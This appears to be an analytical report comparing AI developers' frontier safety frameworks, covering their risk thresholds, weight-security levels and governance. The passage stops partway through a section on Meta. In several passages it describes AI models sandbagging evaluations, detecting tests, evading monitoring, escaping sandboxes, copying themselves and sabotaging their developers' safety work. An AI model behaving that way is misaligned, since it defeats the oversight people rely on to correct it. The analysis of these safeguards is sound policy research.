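# Which risks AI developers' frontier safety frameworks stress, and whether commerce explains the differences

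## What frontier safety frameworks are and how to tell what they stress

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it watches for in its most capable models, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic (2023) used almost the same figures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Biased answers and ordinary scams mostly fall under other company rules. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve developers with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

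METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes it as exploratory and likely to change a good deal. Days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write their own frameworks, and four more have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reprints the core of what they signed. Signatories agreed to assess risks across a model's life, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless they reduced it, to explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and in the extreme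 not to develop or deploy a model at all. Each company still chose which risks to list, so the lists can differ, and the differences may reveal something about the companies.

### From a test result to a release decision

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework has steps explicit enough to trace how a company would handle a newly trained model that is unusually good at biology.

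The company starts with a list of risks. Each risk has a threat model, which specifies who could do harm, how, and with what result. In one threat model for biology, a person with basic technical training uses an AI model to make a known biological weapon. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must apply stronger safeguards. An AI model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could give such a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021.

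Next, biologists and engineers test the model on weapons-related questions and laboratory planning tasks. They have to draw out its full ability, because a model that underperforms on the test will look safer than it is. By METR's count, only seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment on this. Suppose the model helps with most steps, and nobody can rule out that a novice could get through the rest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers in a similar position in 2025, who could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold and added safeguards as a precaution. The imagined company also adds safeguards.

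A company whose model crosses the threshold can still release it once safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, distinguishes two thresholds. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company added no safeguards. An "acceptable deployment threshold" marks how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. When a model crosses the first threshold, the company builds filters that block weapons queries, monitors accounts for suspicious use, tightens protection of the model itself, and documents its evidence that these measures work. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group then recommends a course of action, company leadership accepts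 or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

If the model had been able to engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help, it would have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level. OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development at that level until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

People in the field call such rules if-then commitments. Frameworks usually cover risks, thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and governance, though not all of them include every part. In this case the outcome depended on the company's own judgements about whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough.

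### Four concerns of different kinds

Misuse, misalignment, autonomy and the theft of model weights are different sorts of thing, though comparisons of frameworks tend to put them side by side as if they were four comparable dangers.

Harm can come from misuse, where a person uses the model as a tool to cause it, or from misalignment, where the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The worst case of misalignment is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, change or shut down the model.

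Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, including AI research and copying itself to other machines. It can contribute to harm from either source. A criminal can use an autonomous model to attack a hospital's network, and a misaligned model can use the same skills to escape from its developer. OpenAI defined autonomous replication to cover both cases, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".

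Companies have not always classified autonomy the same way. Anthropic's first policy treated it as a separate danger that could lead to catastrophe even if nobody meant to misuse the model. Eight months later, Dragan and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's main aim on autonomy, as on biology and cyberattacks, was to assess what "threat actors" could do with a capable model. Someone who recorded only whether each company covered autonomy would miss that Anthropic was worried about the model itself, while Google DeepMind was worried mainly about its users.

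Model-weight security is a safeguard. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its protections. In 2023, Anthropic separated the risks of deploying a model from the risks of merely possessing one. Its examples of possession risks were a thief using a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping by itself during internal use. Companies also guard weights because they are expensive to produce, but in a safety framework, theft or escape matters mostly because of what the thief or the model does next. So a long chapter on security shows little about which harm a company fears unless the reader checks which threshold triggers the security measures. At OpenAI in April 2025, for example, the security rule addressed autonomy, because a "High" ability to speed up AI research called for tighter security and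 no other safeguard.

### Security levels, internal use, open weights and marginal risk

The common scale for the security of model weights comes from the research institute RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels by the attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions with each attacker's resources.

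| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
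| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND says an SL4 system "can likely" stop most such attacks, but only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to. It offered its lists of measures as benchmarks rather than a compliance standard, so two companies that both promise SL3 may plan quite different defences. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, the techniques behind a model. A company could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its secrets, so a stated level can mislead if it is unclear which of the two it covers.

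Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. The public cannot misuse the model at this stage, but thieves can steal it, staff can abuse it, and a misaligned model may have access to the company's own code and safeguards. A framework whose rules start only at public release leaves these risks uncovered, possibly for months.

In an open-weight release, by contrast, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter the model. This helps researchers and poorer users who could never train such a model, and it lets people keep sensitive data on their own machines. It also removes most of the safeguards in the biology example. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can strip an open model's protections more easily, that its developer has a harder time monitoring use, and that nobody can recall the weights once they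 are published. As RAND observed, guarding the remaining copies is then pointless. For an open-weight developer, safety therefore depends almost entirely on the decision whether to publish, and a short section on security may reflect that.

Defenders of open release often appeal to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. The idea is reasonable, since few people would object to a model that only repeats a textbook, but it is hard to choose what to compare the model with. The Frontier Model Forum found that Anthropic made its initial assessments against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared its models with those currently available, including open-weight models.

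A moving baseline can let risk climb unnoticed. Suppose a company accepts any model that adds less than three points to some measure of risk, and five models come out in turn, each two points above the last. All five pass, though the fifth is ten points above the original baseline. The Forum calls this "risk creep". Its report also gives the case against a fixed baseline, which could hold back a careful developer while careless ones carry on, and which ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. Anthropic's 2023 policy took a middle course by letting its baseline shift if society's defences improved or dangerous information spread, but not because another company had released a dangerous language model. Two thresholds with identical wording can therefore differ in strictness, depending on the baseline.

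### Reading emphasis from the text

The first thing to check is whether a framework lists a risk, but a framework can address a risk without listing it separately. METR's table of the risks each framework covers has "misalignment" for Google DeepMind, "loss of control" for xAI and Naver, and neither for OpenAI. Yet OpenAI's April 2025 framework, under the heading of cybersecurity, required safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of any system with "High" hacking ability.

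A listed risk can have very different standing, and four steps cover most cases:

- **Absent.** The framework has no entry for the risk. The company may still deal with it elsewhere, as OpenAI did when it moved persuasion out of its framework and into other policies.
- **Under study.** The company names the risk and promises research. OpenAI put autonomous replication here in April 2025, as a "Research Category".
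- **Threshold without a fixed response.** The company describes a worrying level of ability but promises only to review the matter or consider measures.
- **Threshold with a required response.** Reaching the level obliges the company to do something in particular, as with OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology.

Companies' own labels don't match these steps exactly. OpenAI used "Tracked" for its fully regulated risks, while Google DeepMind (2025), in a post updated on 17 April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" to its existing critical ones. Some entries also fit two steps. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a research matter, but it still required a report on safeguards against misalignment for a model with "High" or "Critical" ability in any tracked area. A clause's obligations are therefore a safer guide than its heading.

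When a rule applies also helps show which risks a framework stresses. A rule that applies only to public release protects the public from the product, while one that also applies during training and internal use covers theft of the model, its escape and abuse by staff. The second kind restricts the company more, since it can stall research as well as sales. Anthropic's 2023 policy had both kinds. It required security measures to be ready before the company trained a model at the next danger level, and measures against misuse to be ready before it deployed one.

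Another sign of what a framework stresses is how specifically it describes the developer's response to a risk. "Appropriate safeguards" can mean almost anything, but people can later check whether a company reached a named security level, halted training or had outside experts run a required test. A specific commitment can still be weak, so this sign has to be read together with the others.

Length is a poor guide to what a framework stresses. In Anthropic's first policy, the appendix on autonomy tests runs from page 16 to page 21, while the one on misuse tests takes up about a page. But a model that failed either set of tests fell into the same danger level and set off the same measures. The autonomy appendix was longer because the company had a list of tasks ready to print, while it was still working out its biological tests with outside experts. Google DeepMind's first framework had seven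 thresholds in four areas, though it was only six pages long, as the critical post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* noted. Word counts also mislead, because a short label such as "SL3" can stand for about forty security measures in RAND's benchmark, on top of everything in SL1 and SL2.

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, show how the signs work together. Both list the risk that a model copies itself to other machines. Alder's framework spends two pages on it, mostly on the history of the worry and a survey of research. It ends with a promise that if a model can copy itself to rented servers, leadership "will consider appropriate measures" before public release. Birch's framework has three lines on the risk. If a model completes half of a fixed list of self-copying tasks, Birch stops training it, limits internal use to the test team, and resumes only once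 its weight storage meets SL4.

Suppose each company has a model that passes six of ten such tasks in March, with release planned for June. Alder's engineers keep using the model all spring, and in June its leadership considers the question and may change nothing. Birch stops work in March. Alder's threshold is vague, applies at release and has no fixed response, while Birch's is specific, applies from training onwards and has a required response. Birch gives the risk far more weight, though it writes much less about it. But if Birch's models had been nowhere near passing the test, the same three lines would not have disrupted its work. A strict rule is weaker evidence of a company's priorities when it concerns a distant ability than when the company's next model might trigger it.

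## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks often enough that a claim about any of them needs a version number. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April, and at the end of July it was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed.

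OpenAI's text, version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, is older, dating from 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, and no replacement for version 2 appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxes for models during research and alignment tests for models in internal use, so version 2 probably understates what OpenAI now does. Version 2 still defines OpenAI's thresholds, and OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach in May, when the company published a separate document for regulators.

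### Promises, plans and recommendations

Anthropic sets out its thresholds in a three-column table. The left column lists model abilities and uses that call for stronger protection. The middle column gives what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies' actions. The right column gives the measures Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should take, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

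The middle column summarises plans that Anthropic makes elsewhere, including in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's entries as public goals on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments. One of its firmer commitments is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic has to say how much risk remains after its safeguards and whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. It also has to explain why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether the company's plans are adequate.

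OpenAI tracks three categories of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. Version 2 of the framework does not specify the safeguards for Critical models, and in all three categories OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

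That halt is the most drastic response in any of the three documents, but OpenAI's leadership has considerable discretion in applying it and can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's advice. OpenAI also describes its lists of safeguards as illustrative, so it could skip some of the listed measures without necessarily breaking its own rules.

Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The lower "tracked capability levels" cover significant but less than severe harm. When a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. "The appropriate governance function" has to accept that argument before the model goes to outside users, but Google DeepMind does not say who that is. *Google DeepMind's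 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new section on governance thin.

### Misuse

All three companies set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons capabilities and require a response when a model reaches one. They differ over which people or groups they worry could gain those capabilities.

Anthropic has two thresholds here. The lower one covers weapons that already exist. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe and then use it. Anthropic's response is to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the safeguards it already runs on its models. These include separate models, called classifiers, that screen conversations for weapons content,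 along with exemptions for trusted users and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening.

Anthropic's higher threshold covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it could stand in for the specialist missing from a hypothetical team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Only a few hundred specialists in the world could guide that team to a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic compares the model's help with what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023, so a model can reach the threshold even if a newer rival offers the same help. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic extends protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identifies the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and shares recommendations on detecting them with policymakers.

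OpenAI's High threshold for biology is close to Anthropic's lower one. OpenAI's Critical threshold also concerns new weapons, but a model reaches it if it could either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or run the whole engineering cycle for a known or new threat through connected laboratory equipment. OpenAI's text is stricter than Anthropic's for the worst biological case, because OpenAI would have to stop developing the model, while Anthropic would have to widen its existing safeguards.

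Google DeepMind has a single critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A tracked level below it covers attacks with significant but not severe results. DeepMind's framework has no counterpart to the well-funded team in Anthropic's, and this difference matters for how tightly the two companies think developers should guard their models.

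#### How OpenAI decides what to track

OpenAI is the only one of the three to publish a checklist for which risks get the full treatment. A tracked risk has to meet five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI leads to the severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the model's potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could plausibly be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
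- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people using the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI calls risks that are not on the list but could still contribute to severe harm "research categories". There are five: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging (a model doing worse on a test than it could), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

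In applying its checklist to nuclear risk, OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which makes good tests hard to build. It also points to physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It says persuasion does not fit the criteria, without saying which one it fails. It may well be the last criterion, because persuasion's effects tend to build up slowly across a society.

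Because a risk must be measurable, the risks that are hardest to test for can stay in the research group for a long time, however serious they are. Sandbagging, for example, spoils the tests that OpenAI relies on, and a model that undermines its safeguards may hide the evidence. The requirement is still defensible, because a threshold nobody can test for would not restrain anyone. OpenAI suggests working around sandbagging by assuming the highest score the model might plausibly have achieved.

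#### Cyberattacks and manipulation

The three frameworks treat cyberattacks differently. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

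Google DeepMind has one critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's wording describes what a model can do, which an outsider would find easier to check than an estimate of harm.

Anthropic's table has no cyberattack threshold, and Anthropic gives no reason for this in the policy. It comes closest in the introduction, where it says that it wants to limit the document to "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and that its Usage Policy and other work deal with the rest. Anthropic sets a high bar for what counts as catastrophic, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. An attack that did a few hundred billion dollars of damage would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but might not meet Anthropic's bar. This could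 explain the missing threshold, but Anthropic does not make that argument. Its main safety policy does not specify the point at which hacking ability would change what the company does, though Anthropic may still address hacking in other ways.

Harmful manipulation appears only in Google DeepMind's framework. The threshold is a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in important settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory. It says that this kind of harm develops slowly and that society has other ways to defend itself. OpenAI probably left persuasion out of its framework for much the same reason, whereas Google DeepMind kept the risk on its list but set less demanding security for it.

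### Automated AI research and other autonomy

All three companies have a threshold for models that speed up AI research, because such a model could make every other danger arrive sooner. They measure the speed-up quite differently.

Anthropic's threshold covers several fields in which fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. A model also crosses it if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate.

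The policy includes a worked example of what doubling the speed of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power for training, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale of training then grows 9-fold in one year (3 × 3) and 81-fold in two (9 × 9). Progress has doubled in speed when the 81-fold gain takes only one year. An 18-fold gain would fall well short, because yearly gains multiply, and 18-fold is only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

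The new rate must also be double the one Anthropic would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the change. The trend must also look likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

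In July 2026, Anthropic clarified how its threshold applies when AI tools only make up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. For example, if those sources slowed so much that the yearly gain without AI tools would be only 3-fold, the tools might bring it back up to 9-fold. They would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them, since two years of 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain. But Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because progress would be no faster than before and could simply continue at the same pace. This is sensible if the worry is a runaway process, but it means that AI could be doing a large share of the research without crossing the threshold, unless it also became able to replace the whole research staff.

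OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is harder to reach on this measure. It requires a full generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace has to last for several months. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, five years of progress in one would be a gain of about 59,000-fold (9⁵), against 81-fold for Anthropic's test. The comparison is rough because the companies measure slightly different things, but a model should meet Anthropic's test much sooner. OpenAI partly makes up for this with an alternative test, a research agent better than any human scientist, and with its High threshold. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024.

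Google DeepMind sets two critical levels but gives no figures for the speed-up. A model reaches the "acceleration" level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the "automation" level if it can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, at about the same total cost. This cost limit is stricter than Anthropic's, which allows a factor of five. Google DeepMind may judge both levels partly by how much its own research has sped up, because it considers outsiders unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

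The responses differ as much as the tests. At its Critical level OpenAI has to halt. Google DeepMind has to secure the model's weights and show that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model or puts it to risky internal use, though the requirement to reduce that risk does not delay further development. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious research on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, and test its models' alignment systematically. It also wants its own staff to become better at finding ways past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and it plans to have at least one independent expert review its findings. At least some of these are Roadmap goals, so Anthropic's response to automated research, though specific, is not entirely binding. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched the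 security projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

Other forms of autonomy get much less attention. Only OpenAI has an entry for a model that copies itself and gathers resources, and the response it foresees is to promote the risk to a tracked category. OpenAI lists a misalignment report for long-range autonomy under "Potential response", so it is unclear how firm that requirement is. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no separate threshold for self-copying and treat the ability to act independently as one factor in misalignment risk.

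### Misalignment

Anthropic defines its misalignment threshold by how a model is used as well as by its abilities. People must rely on the model heavily, and it must have wide access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive. The same model used only to answer customers' questions might never reach the threshold. The danger is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects this to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how the company trains its successor or tamper with the evidence about whether that successor is safe.

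The required response is mostly disclosure. Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. The safeguards themselves are in the column for the whole industry. They are limits on what models can reach inside the company, review of the code they write, monitoring of how staff use them, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet those standards but does not guarantee it, because models may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate the results.

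OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use only when a model reaches High cyber ability, one of its six thresholds. It reasons that a model able to break out of its sandbox or get past its monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. This is a good argument for including cyber ability, but it explains less well why a model that speeds up AI research should need only better security at the High level, since that model would also be working inside the company, on the company's code.

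OpenAI can show that its safeguards are sufficient by making one or more of five claims about each way that harm could come about:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own.
- It reliably applies human values in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions, and the instructions rule out the harm.
- People and monitoring systems catch harmful actions in time.
- The model lacks the access it would need to do the damage.

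Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. Engineers can test whether a sandbox contains a model, but evidence that a model has good values is harder to trust if the model can tell when it is being tested. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted when version 2 came out, credits OpenAI with taking misalignment during internal use seriously. But it finds the proposed safeguards inadequate and objects that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that they work.

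Google DeepMind changed its position on misalignment between the last two versions of its framework. Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had two misalignment levels. At the lower level, a model understood its own situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that nobody could rule out that it would undermine human control. At the upper level, nobody could rule this out even while monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind described both levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It said it "may" apply automated monitoring at the lower level, and offered only future research for the upper level.

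In version 3.1, Google DeepMind kept the lower level almost word for word as the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" tracked level and attached duties to it. Once a model reaches this level, the company has to periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research or building the company's own security systems. If Google DeepMind judges the risk of internal use unacceptable, it has to add safeguards. It can also decide that safeguards are unnecessary because the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

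The upper level has no direct successor, although Google DeepMind now treats its two research thresholds as the points at which misalignment could lead to severe harm. The result is slightly odd, because a model that might significantly undermine human control sits at a tracked level, and Google DeepMind reserves those levels for harm that is less than severe.

When a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic and Google DeepMind must each take a specific step, one to report and the other to assess, but each company decides whether to add safeguards. OpenAI's rule requires safeguards, but a model that is dangerous for reasons unrelated to hacking might not trigger it.

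### Security of model weights

Google DeepMind is the most explicit about how well developers should protect model weights. It recommends Security Level 2+ for all of its critical misuse levels, Security Level 3 for accelerated AI research and Security Level 4 for automated AI research. The numbers follow RAND's scale, and "2+" means RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of concrete measures.

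Google DeepMind sees no need for Security Level 3 for models that could help with biological weapons, because the people who would gain most from that help are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. States might well want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but the company expects automated defences to reduce the damage and thinks that higher security would hold back innovation too much. It sets the strictest security for models that can automate AI research, a form of autonomy, because whoever stole one could use it to develop all the other dangerous abilities. It does this even though more of its thresholds concern misuse.

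These levels are recommendations for the whole field, and Google DeepMind allows itself exceptions. It can accept a lower level if it judges the existing security adequate, for instance because that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. It says the entire field would have to take part in Security Level 4.

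Anthropic also mentions RAND's SL4 in its industry-wide column, for models that help create new chemical or biological weapons and for models that automate research. In both cases it says security should be "roughly in line" with that level. Anthropic commits itself to the security standard in its ASL-3 protections. Since May 2025, that standard has not covered attacks by sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has compromised. Anthropic reasoned that a biological catastrophe would probably require many people to have access to an unprotected model, and that a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards would be more likely than theft to give them that access.

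For biological weapons, Google DeepMind recommends a security level just above SL2, while Anthropic recommends one near SL4. Much of this gap comes from their threat models. Google DeepMind considers people with few or moderate resources, and Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars. For known weapons, Anthropic asks the industry only for precautions against opportunistic theft. Both companies say the field needs roughly SL4 for automated research, but neither promises to reach that level unilaterally.

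OpenAI requires security controls at the High level in all three of its tracked categories. It lists practices such as strict limits on access, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock, and audits by outside firms. It refers to general computer security standards but never to RAND's levels, and it does not say whether the controls should be able to stop criminal gangs, foreign intelligence services or both.

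### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a company trains a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems, write the code to exploit them and carry out the attack, all without human help. The model is no better than its predecessors at biology, and it has not made AI research noticeably faster.

At OpenAI, this model would be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a real model in similar terms when the company placed it at that level. Under version 2, OpenAI has to stop developing the model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This applies even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. But OpenAI writes the standard itself, so the halt could last anywhere from a few hours to a year.

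The model would very probably reach Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks. The company would then have to protect the weights to about Security Level 2+, or judge that its current security was good enough. Before any general release, staff would have to write a safety case showing that measures such as monitoring and user checks made severe harm acceptably unlikely. They could consider whether other public models were equally capable and less well protected. Meanwhile, Google's engineers could keep training and using the model. Google DeepMind states that its safeguards against misuse are necessary only for external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by staff.

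The misalignment rules might still apply inside Google. A model that can break into hardened systems may also be able to get around basic oversight. If it also had enough situational awareness, it would reach the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, and Google DeepMind would have to assess the risk of using it internally for sensitive work.

A customer's possible use of the model to shut down a power grid would not in itself cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds, so the table lists no response to it. The model could reach the misalignment threshold if Anthropic relied on it heavily and gave it access to important systems, and Anthropic would then have to discuss it in the next Risk Report. Anthropic could also choose to analyse cyberattacks in that report, since the four thresholds are only the minimum it has to cover. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing development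 in cases its commitments do not cover. Anthropic might therefore treat the model carefully, but no published rule would require it to.

The table uses the four statuses from absent to required response, with notes where a company's text fits none of them neatly.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: biological and chemical weapons | Required response, for known and for new weapons | Required response, at High and Critical | Required response, with a tracked level below the critical one |
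| Misuse: cyberattacks | Absent | Required response, at High and Critical | Required response before external release |
| Misuse: manipulation | Absent | Absent; other policies cover it | Required response, at an exploratory threshold |
| Autonomy: AI research | Threshold with specific plans, some of them goals rather than commitments | Required response: security at High, a halt at Critical | Required response, at two levels |
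| Autonomy: self-copying | Absent as a separate risk | Under study | Absent as a separate risk |
| Misalignment | Threshold with required reporting; safeguards not fixed | Under study, but High cyber ability requires safeguards before large-scale internal use | Threshold with required assessment; safeguards depend on the result |
| Security of model weights | ASL-3 for itself; roughly SL4 recommended to the industry for new weapons and automated research | Listed controls for every High model; no RAND level | Recommended: 2+ for misuse, 3 for accelerated research, 4 for automated research |
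| Model that attacks well-defended systems unaided | No threshold for the attack itself | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | Safety case before general release; development continues |

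## What Meta, xAI and the sellers of cloud services, chips and business software commit to

Nine other companies on METR's list have frameworks, and at least three of them issued new versions in 2026. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April, replaced the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February, and xAI's newest framework (2026) took effect on 30 June. METR compared the frameworks of Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic in December 2025, and any of them may have changed since.

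### Meta works backwards from catastrophe

Meta begins with a list of catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For each one, its staff and outside experts work out threat scenarios, the ways a person or the model itself could cause that outcome. They then identify the abilities and tendencies a model would need in each scenario and choose tests for them. Meta argues that a framework built on outcomes should last longer than one built on abilities, because the catastrophes will stay much the same while models keep changing.

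Meta's criteria require an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or irreversible. They are close to OpenAI's, except that Meta has no separate rule that a risk be measurable. It does require scenarios it can simulate, which is nearly the same requirement. Meta judges whether a danger is new by comparing it with what people could do using existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so a rival's chatbot does not raise the baseline.

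Meta's current list has eight outcomes: three for cyberattacks, three for chemical and biological weapons, and two for loss of control. One of the cyber outcomes is fraud on a scale that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss, for instance through tens of thousands of fake accounts that an AI system runs by itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no threshold for scams. Meta owns several of the platforms where such scams would take place.

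Another cyber outcome is that AI makes it much cheaper to break into a properly defended network. Meta first tests for this with simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and few defences. The model gets ten tries at each puzzle and solves it if any try succeeds. If it solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and does not require harder tests.

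A model can meet this bar while failing most of its tries. If it has the same chance *p* of solving any puzzle on any one try, and the tries are independent, it will solve a share 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ of the puzzles within ten tries. That share reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%, so a model that fails six tries in seven moves on to the harder tests. Meta provisionally rates it "high" and holds back the planned deployment until those tests are finished. In one of them, the model has to break into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms.

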